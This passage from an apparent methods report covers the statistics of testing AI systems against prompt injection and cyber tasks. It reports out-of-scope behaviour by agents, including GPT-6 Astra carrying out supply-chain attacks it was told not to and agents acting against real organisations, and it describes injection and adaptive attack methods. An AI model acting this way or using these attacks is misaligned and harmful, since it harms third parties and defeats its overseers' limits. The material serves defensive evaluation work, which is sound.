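The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints on The Last Ones overlap from 26.2% to 65.2%. The increase from 3 successes to 6 may be a real improvement, but if both checkpoints had the same true rate, ten runs of each would still produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing small counts. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, about 40 runs of each would give a good chance of telling them apart. AISI had other evidence of improvement, since the newer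 checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower. AISI also records how many of the 32 steps each run completes, which gives more information per run than pass or fail. The April checkpoint averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

An infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy early. AISI reported the run separately, which is reasonable because the model did not cause the problem. Counting the run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 71.5% to 61.5%. Testers should specify in the test plan, before any runs, how they will treat interrupted ones, because a tester who decides afterwards can drop unwelcome results.

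The Zero Energy figures also depend on details that an interval doesn't cover. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router error let the models reach internal services directly, no security team was watching, and one of Windows's main protections was off. An interval describes the uncertainty about the rate on that network under those conditions, so it would be no wider if the network were completely unrealistic.

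A claim that a network withstands an AI attacker also has to state the token budget for each run, because a small budget can make a weak network look strong. In its April test, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

These tests have so few runs because each run is expensive. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, or about $129,000 with GPT-6 Astra at $429 per solve. The mail assistant reads a message in seconds, so its tester has much less reason to do so few runs.

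### A percentage without a count

In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects outside the scope of its task. It completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives these percentages but not the number of runs.

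If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that gives both 29.2% and 6.3% after rounding is 48, with 14 and 3 successes. This is only an inference, because some larger numbers, such as 96, also fit, and AISI may have given the models different numbers of runs.

If it is correct, the exact intervals are 17.0% to 44.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 1.3% to 17.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They overlap slightly, but by Fisher's test, a gap that large would occur only about 0.6% of the time if the true rates were equal. Because two systems can clearly differ even when their intervals overlap, a tester who wants to compare two rates should test the difference directly. The zero for GPT-5.5 can't establish that it behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because a true rate of about 6% is still possible after 48 clean runs.

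These calculations assume the 48 runs are independent. If they came from a few scenarios, each repeated several times, the intervals should be wider.

### Repeats of one prompt

The tester of the mail assistant now collects 100 injections with different wordings and runs each one ten times. She can't treat the 1,000 runs as independent evidence about how the assistant handles injections in general.

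Suppose the invoice leaks in 10% of runs overall because about 18 of the 100 wordings work 55% of the time and the other 82 never work. After a few runs of one wording, the tester can guess roughly how its remaining runs will go. More repeats improve her estimate for that wording but provide no information about wordings she hasn't tried.

Statisticians measure this with the within-prompt correlation, ρ, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between prompts. At ρ = 0 every prompt has the same rate, and at ρ = 1 each prompt either always works or never does. In the example, ρ is 0.5.

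The effect on the average follows from adding up variances. If a single run has variance v, the sum of m runs on one prompt has variance mv from the runs themselves and m(m − 1)ρv from the correlation between them. Independent runs would give only mv, so the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the total number of runs by this factor gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

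1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182

More repeats would hardly help. With 100 prompts and ρ = 0.5, three repeats of each prompt give as much information as 150 independent runs, and even unlimited repeats would give no more than 200. A tester who can write more injections will estimate the average better by running 1,000 different ones once each than by repeating the same 100. Repeats are useful for other purposes, such as finding out which wordings are dangerous or how an attack's chances of success grow with each retry.

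The correction is harder to apply to a clean result, because the tester cannot estimate ρ from data in which nothing varies. If none of the 1,000 runs leaks an invoice, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs and about 1.6% for 182. The cautious course is to assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count prompts instead of runs. A hundred clean prompts give a limit of about 3%, which holds for any value of ρ, provided that the prompts are a random sample of the injections the claim is about.

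AISI estimates how long a cyber task models can complete, but the upper end of that estimate depends on only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If the six were a random sample of long tasks, a model that could solve only 61% of all such tasks would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. More attempts at the same six tasks would not change that probability.

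To allow for the grouping, AISI resamples its data in two stages, a method called the hierarchical bootstrap. The analyst draws tasks at random with replacement, then draws runs at random within each task, and recalculates the result. AISI repeats this 1,000 times and reports the spread of the results. The method needs no formula for ρ, but it is no use for a series without failures, because every resample will also have none.

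Pooling across models causes a similar problem. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber exercises had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The exercise covered seven models and two ranges in 122 runs. That is an average of fewer than nine runs for each of the 14 combinations of model and range, and even nine clean runs leave a failure rate of up to 28% possible. The total of 122 would be the right number for a claim about the whole exercise, but almost nobody needs one.

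### Two rates from the same test

Whether the tester should correct for differences between prompts depends on what she wants to claim. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally distinguish two kinds of accuracy she might claim. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

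The mail assistant's leak rate on these 100 injections is 10%, plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. The only uncertainty is that results vary between runs of the same prompt. For all injections of this kind, including those nobody has written yet, the margin widens to plus or minus 4.4 points because the choice of prompts also affects the estimate. A supplier could honestly report the narrower interval, and a customer could easily assume it applies to all injections of this kind.

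NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, also describes mistakes in the other direction. Evaluators often average the scores of all n questions and divide the scores' standard deviation by √n. The resulting interval is valid for the wider population of questions but too wide for the fixed set. According to the summary, two models can also differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the population its questions are drawn from.

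NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds that a system succeeds on a question equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. The analyst fits all systems and questions together. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and got estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals.

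The fitted model also separates variation between questions from variation among answers to the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Despite the matching averages, answers to the same table question were more consistent, and the table questions differed more from one another. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on new questions for the tables, but has more reason to repeat the questions about arguments.

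The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions that are harder to accept in security. A random sample makes some sense for exam questions because they resemble each other, but nobody has a list of all injections to sample from, and an attacker will look for the most effective one. The bell curve for difficulty matters most at its far end, where the rare successful attack lies and the tester has the least data. Testers can also use the model to find poor assumptions, but only if the test produced enough failures to check them against.

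OpenAI and AISI each measured whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope, and they got opposite results. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and judged the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within scope. AISI used far less ordinary scenarios, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and found that GPT-6 Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct because they concern different tasks and configurations. OpenAI's larger number of tasks gives it a more precise figure for everyday coding work, but running more of those tasks would not show how the model behaves in AISI's scenarios.

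### Comparing two versions

Now the developer changes the system prompt and hopes that this has halved the leak rate from 2% to 1%. A test of the change can go wrong in two ways. It can find a difference where there is none, and testers usually accept a 5% chance of that. It can also miss a real difference, and a common choice is to accept a 20% chance. With these choices, each version needs about

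n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 20%. For rates of 2% and 1%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 2,300 per version.

The number of runs depends heavily on how rare the failures are. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% takes about 200 runs per version, while detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes more than 23,000. As a system improves, each further halving of its failure rate takes more runs to confirm. If the runs come from repeated prompts, the tester has to multiply the number of runs by the same factor as before. At ten runs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the 2,300 runs become about 12,700.

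Pairing, or testing both versions on the same prompts, can recover much of this. A wording that is dangerous for one version is often dangerous for the other, so the difference between them on each prompt varies less than the rates themselves. In the earlier test, with 100 prompts, ten runs each and an average rate of 10%, the difference between two versions would have an uncertainty of about 6.2 percentage points if they were tested on separate sets of prompts. The uncertainty would fall to 1.9 points if they were tested on the same prompts and their per-prompt rates moved together perfectly. Real changes fall somewhere between, because a new system prompt may stop some wordings but not others.

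Miller's 2024 paper recommended using paired comparisons, calculating before the test how many questions it needs, and widening intervals when questions are related. He found that accounting for related questions more than tripled the standard error on some popular benchmarks. His method treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, as NIST AI 800-3 does for generalized accuracy. The later NIST document adds the mixed model and a separate treatment of fixed benchmarks. Exact limits are still needed when failures are few.

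### What the guidance covers

Official guidance on the number of runs is mostly general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers language models and agents but only automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges can't meet every aim of an evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to the draft.

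A best-practice document from the international network of AI evaluation institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes the tests relevant to the mail assistant, namely red teaming (testing by people or programs that act as attackers) and tests of agents. For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and Rabanser and colleagues, among others, and notes that many of its own practices still apply.

The NIST centre behind these drafts, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. Its next draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, the help a system gives people beyond what they already know. Comments are open until 22 February.

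### Rates too low to test

Engineers knew that testing has limits long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines targets like the one for aircraft, which is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 34 years.

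Butler and Finelli also considered getting around the problem by combining several separately written programs. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand cases, and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million. The calculation depends on that independence, and confirming it by experiment takes as many tests as measuring the combined rate directly. The same problem arises when someone puts a filter in front of the mail assistant and multiplies the two failure rates, because an unusual wording that gets past the filter may also be more likely to mislead the model.

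Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by expressing a tester's beliefs as probabilities. If the tester considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely before testing, then after n clean runs the probability that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A hundred clean runs justify about even odds that the next hundred will be clean, and very little confidence that the next million will all be clean. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that better evidence from other sources, such as how the developers built the system, can raise the odds, but concluded that it doesn't raise them enough for the most demanding targets.

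Cost is no longer the obstacle for some AI systems. If one run of the mail assistant costs a cent, three million runs cost $30,000, which a large company could pay to support a claim of one in a million. The same number of runs on Zero Energy, at $168 each, would cost about $500 million. It is harder to choose runs that represent the attacks a system will face. Engineers can record the weather and traffic an aircraft meets and reproduce them in the right proportions, but an attacker picks the message that works, so three million runs on ordinary injections put no limit on the success rate of an unusual one. The configuration is also unlikely to stay the same long enough for the result to be very useful.

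### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., February 2025) proposes a way to estimate risk beyond the number of runs tested. A model that gives a safe answer still assigned some probability to a harmful one. The tester estimates that probability for each prompt in a sample, for instance from the model's token probabilities. The estimates can be far smaller than any failure rate she could detect by counting failures. She then measures how the largest estimates grow as the sample gets bigger, and extrapolates to larger samples.

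The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies record events such as floods. Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The tester fits a line to the highest scores in the sample and uses it to estimate the score that only one prompt in a million would exceed.

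Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 injections, one in a hundred has a leak probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and the worst of the thousand has 10⁻⁶. For a prompt ten times rarer, the exponent has shrunk from 9 to 6. If the transformed score follows a straight line, each further tenfold step multiplies the exponent by the same two thirds, giving 4, 2.7 and 1.8. The worst of a million injections would then leak the invoice about 1.7% of the time, even though 1,000 runs of the test set would almost certainly have produced no leaks.

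Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of prompts and found that they could predict failures in sets up to a thousand times larger, for example from a thousand prompts to a million. The behaviours included help with dangerous chemistry and choices that would give a model more power.

The forecast depends on three assumptions. First, the line must stay straight beyond the data, which no test on the small sample can confirm. Second, the tester must be able to estimate tiny probabilities. This is practical for a short fixed output on a model whose token probabilities she can see, but much harder for an agent that can reach the same harmful result by many routes over 20 steps. Third, the prompts in use must come from the same population as the prompts in the test. This is plausible for a million ordinary customers who might set off a failure by accident, but not for an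 attacker who searches for a one-in-a-million prompt, because he can find it without sending all the others.

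## Testing against attackers who retry and adapt

An average failure rate estimates how often ordinary customers will trigger a failure, but it is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who chooses the message, tries again when it fails and needs only one success. If the mail assistant sends an attacker an invoice on the hundredth try, the 99 correct responses before that don't help the company. The relevant measure is the k-attempt success rate, the probability that an attack succeeds at least once in k tries.

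### One success in k tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one try has worked, so

k-attempt success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, the probability that every try fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

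| Success rate of one try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A clean test series is weak evidence that a system can withstand retries. By the zero-failure bound, 100 clean runs still allow a success rate of almost 3% per try, and at that rate an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester has to show that the success rate per try is no higher than about 0.05%, which requires about 5,840 clean runs. That is about 58 clean runs for each try the attacker gets, and the same ratio applies to any number of tries.

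### Attacks of unequal strength

The formula requires the success rate of the specific attack being repeated, but test reports usually give an average over many attacks. Suppose half the injections in a test never work and the other half each work 2% of the time, so the average is 1%. An attacker picks one injection at random and sends it 100 times. If it is one that can work, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The attacker has a 50% chance of picking such an injection, so the overall chance of success is 43%. Using the 1% average in the formula would give 63%.

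The gap arises because increases in p, an attack's per-attempt success rate, have diminishing returns over many attempts. Doubling p from 1% to 2% raises the 100-attempt success rate by only 23 percentage points, while reducing p to zero lowers it by 63. For a given average p, differences between attacks therefore lower the k-attempt success rate of an attacker who picks one attack at random and keeps using it.

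The attacker can do better by picking a new injection at random before each try. Each try then has a 1% chance of working, and his chance of succeeding at least once returns to 63%. If he has learned elsewhere which injections work, it is 87%. In an extreme case, one injection in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one at random and keeps repeating it has a 1% chance of ever succeeding, but one who tries every injection on the list is certain to succeed. A tester who reports a k-attempt rate should therefore state whether the tries repeated one attack or used different ones.

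She can also measure the rate directly instead of calculating it from an average. If she runs one injection n times and it succeeds c times, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 25 runs, the estimate for ten tries is 65%. Putting the observed 8% into the simpler formula gives 57%, and that method comes out too low on average. She does this for each injection and averages only at the end, which preserves the differences between them. The method works up to k = n, and any figure for more tries is an extrapolation.

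### What limits the number of tries

Companies can reduce k with rate limits, account bans and detection. A rate limit helps only against an attacker who has little time or few accounts. If the mail assistant accepts ten messages a day from each sender, an attacker needs ten days to make 100 tries from one address, but only one day from ten addresses.

Detection can end the attack altogether. Suppose monitoring catches each failed try with probability d, and the company then blocks the attacker for good. Each try succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails unnoticed, and he can try again. Adding up his chances over all possible tries gives an eventual success rate of

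p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%) and failures are never detected, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. Detecting 5% of failures and banning the account reduces his chance to 17%, and detecting half reduces it to 2%. The value of a ban depends on how hard the account is to replace. At 5% detection, each new account gives him another 17% chance, and ten accounts give him an 84% chance overall.

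These controls rely on the attacker sending every attempt himself. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it. In that case k is the number of times agents read the page or document, and the attacker may have no account to ban.

An attacker can also practise on another system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Later tests showed that some families of attacks worked across models and scenarios, and that attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones. An attacker could make all his failed attempts on a model he runs himself, and the company's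 logs might then contain only the successful one.

A count of attempts is hard to interpret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment in 2026 that invited strangers to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. If the emails were independent runs, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%.

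The attempts were not independent. After about 500 emails, the assistant recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. When it processed emails in batches, a few obvious attacks at the start made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks, so Irarrázaval switched to a fresh context for each email. He had also told it not to reply, so most attackers got no feedback. The volume of mail and rapid requests led Google to suspend the assistant's account, and he needed three days to get it back. A company should expect its own usage limits to have the same effect, since an attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to shut the assistant down.

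VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 produced very different results depending on the environment and safeguards. On a system with a graphical interface and no extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack worked in 200 attempts. Customers who know only which model an assistant uses therefore have little idea how well it will resist repeated attacks.

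### Measured results by number of attempts

CAISI published early measurements in January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Its study used AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated tools for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an ordinary request, and the data it had to read contained malicious instructions.

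CAISI then took five of the attacker's tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script and stealing files for ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If each attack had worked 57% of the time, the chance of all 25 attempts failing would have been less than one in a billion. The 80% average therefore means that some attacks almost never worked, however often CAISI repeated them. CAISI also warned against relying on the average, because a rare theft of files can do more damage than a frequent harmless email.

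That model is now two years old, and newer ones resist known attacks much better. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models scored too close to the maximum to tell them apart.

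Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) uses a newer one. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers, CAISI and the UK's AISI. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected from a red-teaming competition because they transferred well between models. The last column below shows what the formula would predict if every try had the same chance:

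| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

All three measured figures are below the prediction, so the chances must have been unequal. The comparison between developers is less certain because Anthropic ran the test, using its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some.

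The system card also gives results for Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks automatically and made 200 attempts in each scenario. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, so a customer who saw only the success rate would badly underestimate a persistent attacker. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, Shade would have broken about 27 scenarios, which shows that the successes were concentrated in the weaker ones. They were even more concentrated in tasks where the model operates a computer's graphical interface. The success rate there was almost the same, at 0.54%, but all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was about 7.5%.

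With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood ten attack attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample, up to 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable to an attacker who gets ten attempts. One safeguard inspects incoming data and another inspects outgoing actions, and Anthropic says that they fail independently. Acting at different points doesn't establish this, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave about pairs of safeguards.

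In a comparison of developers' safety documents from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic reported results by number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. Gray Swan has since begun publishing a tracker of many developers' models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, rates of compromise within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says the 15 attacks were all different, so the figures do not show how often an attacker would succeed by sending the same message 15 times.

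### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

So far we have assumed that p is the same on every try, but an attacker who learns from his failures can raise it. Suppose he starts with a message that works 1% of the time and, after 50 failures, finds a wording that works 20% of the time. The probability that his first 100 tries all fail is then less than one in 100,000, compared with 37% if he had kept the original message.

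Many developers test defences with a fixed list of published attacks, which can't show how well those defences withstand attackers who retry and adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They designed attacks for each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate prompts, scores how close each one came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attacked, although a fixed list of published attacks had failed in all of them.

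Two of the defences rely on instructions in the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

These results do not provide a k-attempt rate for an ordinary attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources, and in some settings full access to the model's weights, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They mention an older automated method that queries the target 512 times in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in total, to produce a 20-token suffix. A rate limit would make that impractical against a live service, but not against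 the attacker's own copy of an open model. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, while a commercial product may combine several.

CAISI found a similar effect with a smaller effort. Its staff and red teamers from AISI developed attacks for the upgraded Claude model on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

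Adaptive tests differ in how closely the attacker adapts to the model being tested. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade had learned on earlier models and then attacked Opus 5 in the same scenarios. This is a harder test than a list of old attacks but an easier one than an attacker trained against Opus 5. Anthropic thinks its tests give the attacker an advantage, because real attackers risk detection with every try and don't usually know the target deployment. That view is reasonable for the mail assistant, because an outside sender never sees the summaries, but less so for jailbreaks, because the attacker reads every refusal.

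A claim about resistance to attack should state what the attacker knew, what they saw after each attempt, how many attempts they had, and whether they could practise elsewhere. A fixed list of attacks is still useful for checking that old ones haven't started working again after an update.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt, which makes it mathematically impossible to stop every attack through repeated testing and repair. Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the article in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The full proof is in his preprint.

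He starts with the set of all possible prompts, which are strings of any length. A policy divides them into those it allows and those it "deems unacceptable and blocks". A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. Vassilev treats guardrails as checkers. His argument then has four steps:

1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite. If it were finite, it would have a longest member, and adding a harmless opening sentence to that one would give a longer prompt that the policy also blocks.
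2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a search program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. The search program has a fixed part and needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits.
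4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, which contradicts the statement. It therefore never succeeds, and there are true statements that the checker cannot verify.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, based on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel's theorem says that a consistent system of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

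That conclusion does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output x, not whether x is harmful. By definition, x is a prompt that the policy already blocks, and a guardrail can block a message without proving anything about it. The search program has to list the blocked prompts, so the proof works only if a program can identify them.

A system that refuses every prompt is a counterexample to the claim that every policy can be evaded. The four steps still apply to it, so there are truths about program length that its checker can't verify, but no prompt gets through. That system is useless, but a more useful counterexample is a help page that accepts only 50 listed questions and gives a prewritten answer to each.

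Another impossibility argument handles this case better. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. Safety is non-trivial partly because a program that refuses everything is safe. The theorem rules out a universal test for safety but doesn't imply that every system is unsafe. The paper also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a system may be safe even though nobody can prove it, which is different from concluding that an attack must exist.

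Vassilev offers a second version of his theorem for real models, which limit the length of prompts. This version has a further problem, because a program can always output a prompt by containing it in full. The statement about program length is therefore false for every prompt once n is large enough. A window of a million tokens, at four characters per token, holds about 32 million bits. The search program would have to be shorter than that, but it has to include the guardrails. If one guardrail is a language model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, it alone takes up 128 billion bits. Vassilev leaves the size of the program's fixed part out of his analysis.

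Even if Vassilev's conclusion were correct, it would establish only that a successful prompt exists, not the value of p or k. The prompt might be so rare that nobody would find it in a lifetime of trying. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one.

The proof also does not depend on non-determinism. It classifies each prompt as either blocked or allowed, without accounting for sampling or repeated runs, so it would apply equally to a model at temperature 0 with perfectly repeatable arithmetic. It fits a non-deterministic assistant less well, because a prompt that the assistant refuses in nine runs out of ten fits neither category.

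Still, it would be unwise to assume that an assistant that reads free text can resist every prompt. The best evidence for this caution is experimental. Nasr and colleagues found none of the 12 defences robust, and contestants broke all 13 models in the competition that CAISI analysed. Vassilev also argues, without relying on Gödel, that nobody has the resources to test every string that fits in a modern context window.

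### Making attacks too expensive

In its June 2026 announcement of the proof, NIST describes Vassilev's three-part response. Red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, developers continuously update the guardrails against those prompts, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

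If each try succeeds with probability p and costs the attacker c, he needs 1/p tries on average for one success, which costs him c/p. At ten cents a try and p = 1%, a leaked invoice costs him $10. An update that halves p raises this to $20. If the company instead bans him after every 20 tries and a new account costs $5, each try costs 25 cents more and the cost of an invoice rises to $35. None of these costs would deter someone who can use an invoice to steal thousands of dollars. The calculation also has to include every company where the same attack works, because he pays only once to discover it.

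Constant red teaming needs more labour than most organisations have, which is one reason developers automate it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models.

Continuous updates don't necessarily improve security. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers an experiment by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, who used two automated tools to attack the small model Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on unseen attacks. At worst, attacks succeeded against the copy trained on the larger collection on 19 of 40 tasks, and against the other on 11. That difference could be chance, since two equally good defences would produce a gap at least this large about one time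 in ten. However, the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the more productive tool had mostly reworded a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else.

Their own system rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. After retraining with this system, attacks from existing lists worked less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so 10% is not an estimate for ordinary use. They also measured how many of users' tasks the agent could still complete. Under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than their system did, but the agent behind it completed only 16% of users' tasks because the filter discarded whole documents.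 A team that updates its guardrails after every new attack can drift towards refusing everything unless it also tracks task completion.

Every update also invalidates the k-attempt rates measured before it. Limits on impact are less affected, because they don't depend on which prompts the model resists. If the mail assistant has no permission to send anything outside the company, it can't forward the invoice there, whatever message the attacker finds.

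## Judging outputs, reproducing findings and checking fixes

A measured failure rate is only as accurate as the judgment of whether the attack worked in each run. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test oracle that misjudges 2% of runs makes more errors than there are successful attacks, so the measured rate can be badly wrong.

### Choosing a test oracle

The simplest oracle searches for an exact string, and it works well when the tester chooses the string. She can put an invented account number in the test invoice, then search for it in everything the assistant sends out. The number won't turn up by chance, so false alarms are rare. Misses are more likely, because an injection can make the assistant write the digits as words. Exact matching doesn't work for judging a summary. NVISO recommends testing limits on behaviour instead. One such limit is that no mail goes to an address outside the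 company.

A check on system state looks at what changed, such as the mail log, the files or the database. It suits agents because the harm usually comes from an action, and the check doesn't depend on what the agent writes about that action. But it covers only the channels the tester monitors. If the assistant loads an image from a web address that contains the account number, the number leaves the company without appearing in the mail log. The check would also pass a run in which the assistant tried to send the invoice while the mail server was down. The tester should therefore count attempted and completed actions separately.

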